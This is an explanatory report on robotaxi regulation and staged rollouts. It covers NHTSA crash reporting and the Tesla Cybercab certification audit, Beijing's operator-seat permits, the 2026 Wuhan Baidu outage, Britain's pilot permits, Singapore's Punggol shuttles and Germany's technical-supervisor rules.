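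### Federal crash reports

Companies must report crashes to NHTSA under its Standing General Order wherever they operate. The current version, the third amendment, took effect in June 2025. It covers crashes on public roads in which the automated driving system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or set off an airbag. They report less serious crashes monthly if the crash caused more than $1,000 of property damage.

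For driver-assistance systems, companies have to report only the more serious crashes. If a driverless Tesla in Austin scraped a parked car and caused $2,000 of damage, Tesla would have to report it, but it would not have to report the same crash by one of its Level 2 cars in San Francisco if there was no injury or airbag deployment. Comparing Tesla's crash counts in the two places would therefore make the Bay Area service look safer than it is.

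The order also doesn't cover near misses or traffic violations, such as Tesla's alleged speeding in school zones. Companies don't have to report how many miles they drive, so the federal data alone isn't enough to calculate a crash rate. In California, the state's mileage reports can partly fill that gap.

### Cars without a steering wheel or pedals

A manufacturer needs federal approval if its car lacks equipment that the standards require. Under Part 555, NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer each year. This limit effectively caps fleet growth, though the agency did not design it for staged rollouts. A company that depended on the exemption would need more than one year's allowance to put 4,000 cars, roughly Waymo's fleet, on the road.

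Zoox took this route after first certifying its own vehicle, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Zoox was entitled to certify it. The agency closed the inquiry in August 2025 after Zoox fulfilled a list of requests, according to Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* (2026).

On 22 August Zoox applied for an exemption from eight standards. According to Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026), Zoox argued that its vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that complied. NHTSA approved a limited commercial deployment nearly a year later, in July 2026, and Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas the following month. The exemption did not remove the need for state permission. In California, Zoox still holds only pilot permits and can't charge for rides.

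NHTSA is also changing the standards. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for automated vehicles, one of eight rule changes it had started work on in the previous year, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). The existing standards stay in force until the agency finishes changing them. Primary Ignition thinks the brake-pedal change is unlikely to take effect before 2028.

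### The Cybercab audit

Tesla certified that its Cybercab met every applicable standard rather than applying for an exemption, and put the car into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit covers about 1,000 cars and will examine how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable.

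The word "applicable" is probably central to Tesla's case. A company could argue that a rule about a driver's controls has no purpose in a car without a driver. The brake standard makes that argument difficult, because it requires a foot control to activate the brakes, and Primary Ignition reports that NHTSA had already said a car without one could not be certified. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, sees no reasonable interpretation under which the Cybercab complies.

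Later in September NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 detailed requests under oath. The agency asked whether Tesla had certified the cars with temporary human controls and then removed them, and whether people inside could move the car using the touchscreen, according to dpa-AFX's *NHTSA Orders Tesla To Answer Questions On Cybercab Certification* (2026).

The order set a deadline of 30 September. UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response* reports that Tesla replied by a deadline of 30 October and asked NHTSA to keep its answers confidential. The later date suggests an extension. The only substantial document left public was a 30-page guide for emergency crews, which confirms that crews can move the car using its touchscreen after a camera verifies their identity. By then, NHTSA had not found that the Cybercab broke any standard.

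Philip Koopman predicted that Tesla might rely on a "creative interpretation" of the rules, and that regulators could take years to resolve the question while the cars stayed on the road. Operating in the meantime gives Tesla a head start over companies that wait for an exemption. But if NHTSA rules against it, Tesla might have to take its Cybercabs out of service even if they drive well. Such a ruling could also affect Tesla's authorisation in Texas, which depends on the cars meeting federal standards or holding an exemption.

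A company planning a similar launch should keep enough conventional cars to maintain its service, as Tesla could with the Model Y. It should also separate evidence about the vehicle's equipment from evidence about its driving, because it could not use a clean crash record to answer a question about the brake pedal.

### Could Congress override the states?

Federal law limits what states can require of a vehicle's design. Covington thinks two of California's new requirements, a two-way voice link for emergency crews and an indicator showing that the automated system is on, may intrude on NHTSA's authority. A court could strike down those requirements and leave the permit sequence in place.

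The SELF-DRIVE Act, which was before Congress in May 2026, would go much further. Sidley explains that it would stop states from restricting the introduction of an automated driving system once its manufacturer had developed a safety case. California also requires a safety case, but its DMV can reject one it finds inadequate. If the federal bill let a company satisfy the requirement without a regulator's approval, it could make California's system more like Texas's.

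Sidley considered the bill's prospects uncertain, and California was still enforcing its own rules in late 2026. A separate bill from Representative Kevin Mullin of California would add a federal requirement that companies improve how their cars perform in emergencies. Lurie and San Francisco's transit and public safety officials support it.

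## Meeting the rules in China, the United Kingdom and elsewhere

American states mostly regulate whether a robotaxi needs a safety operator, while Beijing has also regulated which seat the operator sits in. Britain has created a separate legal route for cars that don't need an operator. Singapore's transport authority decides when each group of riders may board.

### Beijing's seat-by-seat permits

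In 2021 Beijing divided robotaxi testing into three steps, according to China Daily's *Beijing Enters into Robotaxi Commercialization* (2023). The safety operator would start in the driver's seat, move to the front passenger seat and then leave the car. In practice the city added a step in which the operator sat in the back.

| Permit | Where the operator sat | Cars allowed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Front passenger seat | 14 in total |
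| November 2022 | Back seat | Up to 10 each for Baidu and Pony.ai |
| April 2023 | Nobody in the car; remote oversight | 10 each for Baidu and Pony.ai |

All three permits covered 60 square kilometres (23 square miles) of Yizhuang, a southern suburb where the city runs a demonstration area for automated driving. Under the first permit, Baidu offered free rides from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m., according to China Daily's *Beijing approves nation's first driverless robotaxi permits*. A Baidu vice-president expected fully driverless cars within six months, but these took about a year to arrive. Companies could charge for driverless rides from September 2023.

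Keeping the area the same while moving the operator was a good way to run the test, because officials could rule out unfamiliar streets as the cause of any new problem that appeared after a move.

Putting an employee in the back seat is harder to justify as protection against crashes. Someone there can't reach the steering wheel or pedals in time, so unless the company fits a stop button in the back, the car is almost as exposed to crashes as a driverless one. But the employee can help a worried passenger, or climb into the front and move a stuck car. This stage is therefore a reasonable way for remote staff to practise with help close by.

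To get the first of these permits, a company also had to meet requirements for mileage, number of orders and safety under Beijing's regulation, according to Xinhua Silk Road. Counting orders is sensible because each one includes a pick-up and a drop-off, which test driving can leave out. Officials also looked at particular situations. Global Times reports that Pony.ai's October 2021 licence for tests with nobody at the wheel covered unprotected left turns, temporary roadworks and rain.

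Fleets this small can't produce much evidence about rare crashes, whatever the thresholds. If a company's ten cars each drove 100 miles a day during the five months of the back-seat step, they would cover about 150,000 miles. By the zero-event rule, zero crashes over that distance would rule out only crash rates above one per 50,000 miles.

Beijing repeated the sequence on faster roads. In early 2025, it first allowed expressway tests with nobody in the driver's seat, on routes totalling nearly 90 kilometres, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Launches Unmanned Autonomous Driving Tests on Expressways and Highways*. By then, driverless cars had been carrying passengers on Yizhuang's streets for well over a year.

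By October 2026 more than 1,500 vehicles had covered over 70 million kilometres in the demonstration area, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026). This total includes delivery vehicles, road sweepers and patrol vehicles, so it is poor evidence about robotaxis.

### The Wuhan outage and the licence halt

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on main roads in Wuhan. The Chinese news site iFeng gives the most detailed account, in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). The cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal-risk response and stopped them where they were. Several vehicles behind them could not avoid a collision. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours because neither the SOS button nor the phone in the back brought help, and traffic police had to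 rescue the passenger.

Local police attributed the outage to a probable system fault, and Baidu had not commented on the cause when The Straits Times published *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* in April. If iFeng is right, each car behaved as designed. Stopping in the lane may be tolerable when one car loses its connection, but it is dangerous when a whole fleet does it at once. The remote staff who would normally help could not reach the cars because the connection was down. Roadside crews would also have been overwhelmed, since ten crews taking 20 minutes per car would need more than three hours to clear 100 cars.

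Three national agencies in China called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to review their programmes. Regulators also stopped issuing new licences, according to anonymous sources in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. The halt prevented companies from adding cars, starting test projects or entering new cities. Baidu had to stop operating in Wuhan, but Pony.ai and WeRide continued their existing services.

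This was a blunt response because it held back companies whose cars had not failed, but it was defensible while nobody knew whether those cars would also stop in traffic if they lost their connection. Regulators had frozen approvals once before, in late 2024, after people in Wuhan protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs. A company planning to expand in China therefore has to allow for delays even if its own safety record is good.

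The 2026 halt may have been looser than the first reports suggested. Pony.ai's fleet grew 37%, from 1,446 cars at the end of March to 1,975 at the end of June, according to *Các hãng taxi tự lái Trung Quốc tăng số lượng phương tiện*, on the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới. Some of the added cars may already have had licences or been outside China. San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that authorisations were back in force by late July. Earlier that month, most of Baidu's Wuhan cars were still under covers in car parks.

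In August China published a mandatory national safety standard, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It applies to cars with and without a back-up driver and requires a way to override and deactivate the system, according to CNA's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

A draft from June addressed the Wuhan failure more directly. iFeng reports that the draft required the car's own system to respond reasonably when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. The Wuhan cars responded without outside help by stopping in the road, so the rule would prevent a repeat only if testers judge stopping on a busy road to be unreasonable.

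Cities will still make many of the decisions. The head of Guangzhou's test zone told Báo Mới that approval of a vehicle model there applies only to a set area and number of cars. Some other cities open a large area but issue very few number plates, so companies have to serve a smaller one. A few cars spread across the whole area would leave riders waiting and staff too far away to help.

In late October 2026, Guangzhou let the carmaker XPeng carry passengers with a safety operator in the driver's seat. Only about a month later, XPeng announced rides for invited passengers with that seat empty. Its chief executive, He Xiaopeng, said the whole change had taken eight months, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development* (2026). He may have been counting earlier tests without passengers. He called the new rides a step toward fully driverless operation,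 so an employee may still have been elsewhere in the car.

### Britain's trials and pilot permits

Companies can test any level of automation on any British road if the car is roadworthy and insured and someone, inside or outside it, is ready, able and willing to resume control. The government's guidance *Automated passenger service permits* (2026) explains that this person has the same legal responsibility as any other driver. Until 2026, a company that wanted to carry passengers during a trial also needed an ordinary taxi, private hire or bus licence.

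The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* will introduce a full system for regulating self-driving cars, which the UK government expects to complete in the second half of 2027. One organisation will be responsible for how the car drives, and the same organisation or another will deal with problems during journeys with nobody in the driver's seat. To allow small driverless pilots before then, the government brought forward the part of the act that covers passenger services. That part took effect on 15 May 2026.

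A driverless passenger pilot needs three approvals.

| Approval | Who handles it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle special order | Vehicle Certification Agency | Exempts named vehicles from rules such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended |
| Listing as self-driving | Transport secretary | Recognises that the car can drive itself safely and lawfully without a person monitoring it |
| Automated passenger services permit | Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) | Allows the company to carry passengers |

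The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) requires the system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver," a higher standard than the human average. Officials audit the company's processes, assess its safety case and then check a sample of its evidence with their own tests on roads, on a track and in simulation. California's DMV also reviews a safety case, but Britain's guidance goes further by making these spot tests part of the assessment. The guidance sets no minimum mileage.

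The special order lists the permitted cars by identification or registration number, so officials can control the size of the fleet. The company must tell officials about certain hardware and software changes before making them. It must also give notice of a reportable event, such as a collision, within 24 hours and submit a fuller report within 30 days.

Remote staff may only advise the system, so a company that relies on remote driving to free stuck cars, as Tesla has in Austin, would have to change its methods. Cars without a driver's seat or manual controls are unlikely to get approval under the current vehicle rules, which would probably exclude the Cybercab and Zoox's vehicle.

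Britain has no equivalent of Beijing's passenger-seat step. The driverless pilot excludes any car that needs someone to monitor it and intervene immediately. The rules for trials require a person who can resume control, and a monitor with only a stop button can't do that. Tesla's original arrangement in Austin would therefore seem to fit neither route unless a remote driver was also ready to take over.

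The first pilot permits will last about 12 to 18 months, although the legal maximum is five years. Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026) records that a company must apply for renewal between six and two months before its permit expires. A company with a 12-month permit would have at most ten months of driverless results to show when it applied. Twenty cars each driving 100 miles a day could cover about 600,000 miles in that time. If they had no crashes, that would be just enough to show a crash rate below one per 200,000 miles.

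### Who can refuse a British permit

If a service resembles a taxi or private hire service, every local authority that licenses taxis where the service would operate must consent. In London that authority is Transport for London (TfL). Road authorities and the emergency services have a right to comment if the service would substantially affect them, but they cannot veto it.

The authority has six weeks to consent or refuse. If it doesn't reply, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. A refusal with written reasons ends the application, and the act provides no specific right of appeal.

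The authority can't consent to part of an application. If it would accept 20 cars but not 200, it has to persuade the company to lower the number before the formal request arrives. The government encourages these early talks, which are when a city can most influence the stages of a rollout.

Local authorities don't have to assess how well the cars drive, because national agencies with the technical expertise do that. Local authorities can consider congestion, parking, empty cars circling between rides and the fit with local transport plans. This gives British cities a power that San Francisco lacks.

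London had not decided how it would use this power. *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), published in October by the London Assembly Transport Committee, an elected scrutiny body, noted that TfL had promised guidance on its decisions but given no date for it. The six-week limit would apply whether or not TfL had issued the guidance.

The committee wants the government to hand TfL the power to issue permits. It was also unconvinced that safety results from American cities would apply to London's complex road network. The doubt is reasonable because the comparisons in those studies use American roads and drivers. Supervised driving in London could help resolve it.

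### What Wayve and Waymo could do in London

Uber and the British company Wayve started carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, using the older licensing route. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that TfL licensed the cars as private hire vehicles. A licensed driver must therefore sit at the wheel, stay ready to intervene and take legal responsibility for the whole journey. Tesla's Bay Area service has a similar legal basis.

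More than 100,000 people had joined Uber's interest list by August, according to Business Motoring's *TfL grants Wayve and Uber Private Hire Vehicle licences*. UA.News' *Uber launches Britain’s first autonomous taxi service in London*, summarising an Autocar report, put the fleet at only 15 cars. One car stopped behind a vehicle parked in the middle of the road in Whitehall, apparently mistaking it for the end of a queue, and the safety driver steered around it. A driverless car would have needed remote advice, and the traffic behind would have had to wait until the advice came.

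As of early September, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the process for getting a permit to remove the driver, according to Popa.

Waymo was testing in London with safety drivers and had hoped to open a full service by September. On 20 October it still aimed to launch in the city that year, according to CNA's *Waymo to launch autonomous ride-hailing in Madrid next year* (2026). By mid-November it had no permit from the DVSA, and Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (2026) reported that the launch was not expected until 2027. Waymo's driverless record in the United States could support its British safety case, but California's freeway ban could count against it.

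Starting with a supervised service let Wayve launch sooner and learn how London's passengers use it. Its cars will still need the full driverless assessment later, and some evidence from the supervised service may not apply to that assessment. The current cars are Ford Mustang Mach-Es, but Wayve plans to use Nissan-built vehicles for its driverless service, according to The Business Times' *Uber and Wayve win licences for supervised robotaxis in London*.

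### Singapore's Punggol shuttles

Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA) has overseen the introduction of self-driving shuttles on three routes in Punggol, a north-eastern housing estate with places that are hard to reach by public transport. The ride-hailing company Grab runs two of the routes with WeRide's technology, and the transport company ComfortDelGro runs the third with Pony.ai's. The shuttles are closer to small buses than to taxis, but their rollout is a useful example because the government announced it step by step.

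| Date | Stage on Grab's routes |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Testing begins, with mapping and route familiarisation |
| Early January 2026 | Union leaders ride, after 10,000 km of testing on the first route |
| 12 January | Invited residents ride free on weekdays |
| 1 April | Free rides open to the public |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | Planned start of fares and public on-demand rides |

Punggol's self-driving shuttles covered their first 10,000 kilometres without an incident, according to The Straits Times' *First self-driving shuttle vehicles in Punggol to start serving public* (2026). By the zero-event rule, this excludes only rates above one incident per 3,300 kilometres, or about 2,100 miles. The distance was a fair amount of practice on a 10-kilometre route but weak evidence of safety, so keeping an operator behind the wheel made sense. Marshals also stood at the stops to help passengers.

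The LTA found its first riders partly through grassroots organisations. By the end of February about 740 people had taken a ride, and 99% said they would recommend the service, according to AsiaOne's *2 of 3 autonomous shuttle routes in Punggol to open* (2026). A more useful survey of about 900 passengers in July found that almost 60% preferred to choose where they got on and off, and about 40% preferred more direct routes.

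Grab responded by planning on-demand trips between the existing stops, which it would try with invited riders first. It also postponed its S$4 fare from mid-year to the fourth quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Revenue service for Punggol self-driving shuttles delayed to Q4* (2026). Riders may recommend a free trip they enjoyed without wanting to take the same route every day, so the near-perfect score was weak evidence that the service was useful.

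On 17 January, before ComfortDelGro's programme had admitted any residents, one of its vehicles hit a road divider. The LTA found that the vehicle had responded correctly to an object on the road, and that the collision happened after the safety operator took over. The company stopped for about two weeks, retrained all its operators for a week and began to monitor them more closely, according to The Straits Times' *ComfortDelGro rolls out invitational rides on its autonomous shuttle service in Punggol* (2026). The LTA and the company also reviewed the procedure for switching between automated and manual driving.

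A safety operator can cause a crash as well as prevent one. If a company counts every takeover as a fault in the system, it will miss the operator's errors. Wong (2026) reported in *ComfortDelGro begins free autonomous shuttle rides in Punggol* that ComfortDelGro began invited rides on 7 April and opened to the public on 22 June.

By July, six of Grab's safety operators were training to supervise the shuttles from a command centre, which suggests that the company is preparing to take operators out of the vehicles. Trained remote staff are necessary for that step but aren't enough to make it safe. Anyone judging the programme should ask the LTA what driving results it would also require. After what happened in Wuhan, they should also ask for a test with the data connection cut, even though ComfortDelGro says its vehicles can cope with that.

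### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow Level 4 cars to drive in approved areas with nobody inside. A technical supervisor outside the car must be available to switch off the automated system or approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes when it can't continue by itself. This role is a form of remote assistance and has the same limits.

If the car loses its connection to the supervisor, the law requires it to stop by itself in the safest possible place. This is safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but an outage could still halt every car in a fleet at once.

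Testing needs a separate permit. The Chinese developer Momenta told Global Times that it received one in July 2026 for Level 4 tests across Germany. It would need further approval to run a regular driverless service.

### How the four systems compare

Regulators in Beijing and Singapore divide the rollout into small steps, while those in Britain and Germany mainly set the requirements a driverless service must meet and leave companies to plan how to meet them.

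| | Who sets the stages | Must a person be aboard? | What ends that requirement | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | City authorities | Not after the final step | Permits based on mileage, orders and safety | Operator's position, area and fleet size |
| Britain | Companies, within national rules and with local consent | Yes in private hire services; no in approved driverless pilots | Safety case, audit and official tests | The assessment criteria |
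| Punggol | Land Transport Authority, with the operators | Yes, behind the wheel | A decision by the authority | Distance driven, rider numbers and survey results |
| Germany | Companies, within federal and state approvals | No, but a technical supervisor must be available outside | Approval of the vehicle and its operating area | The legal requirements |
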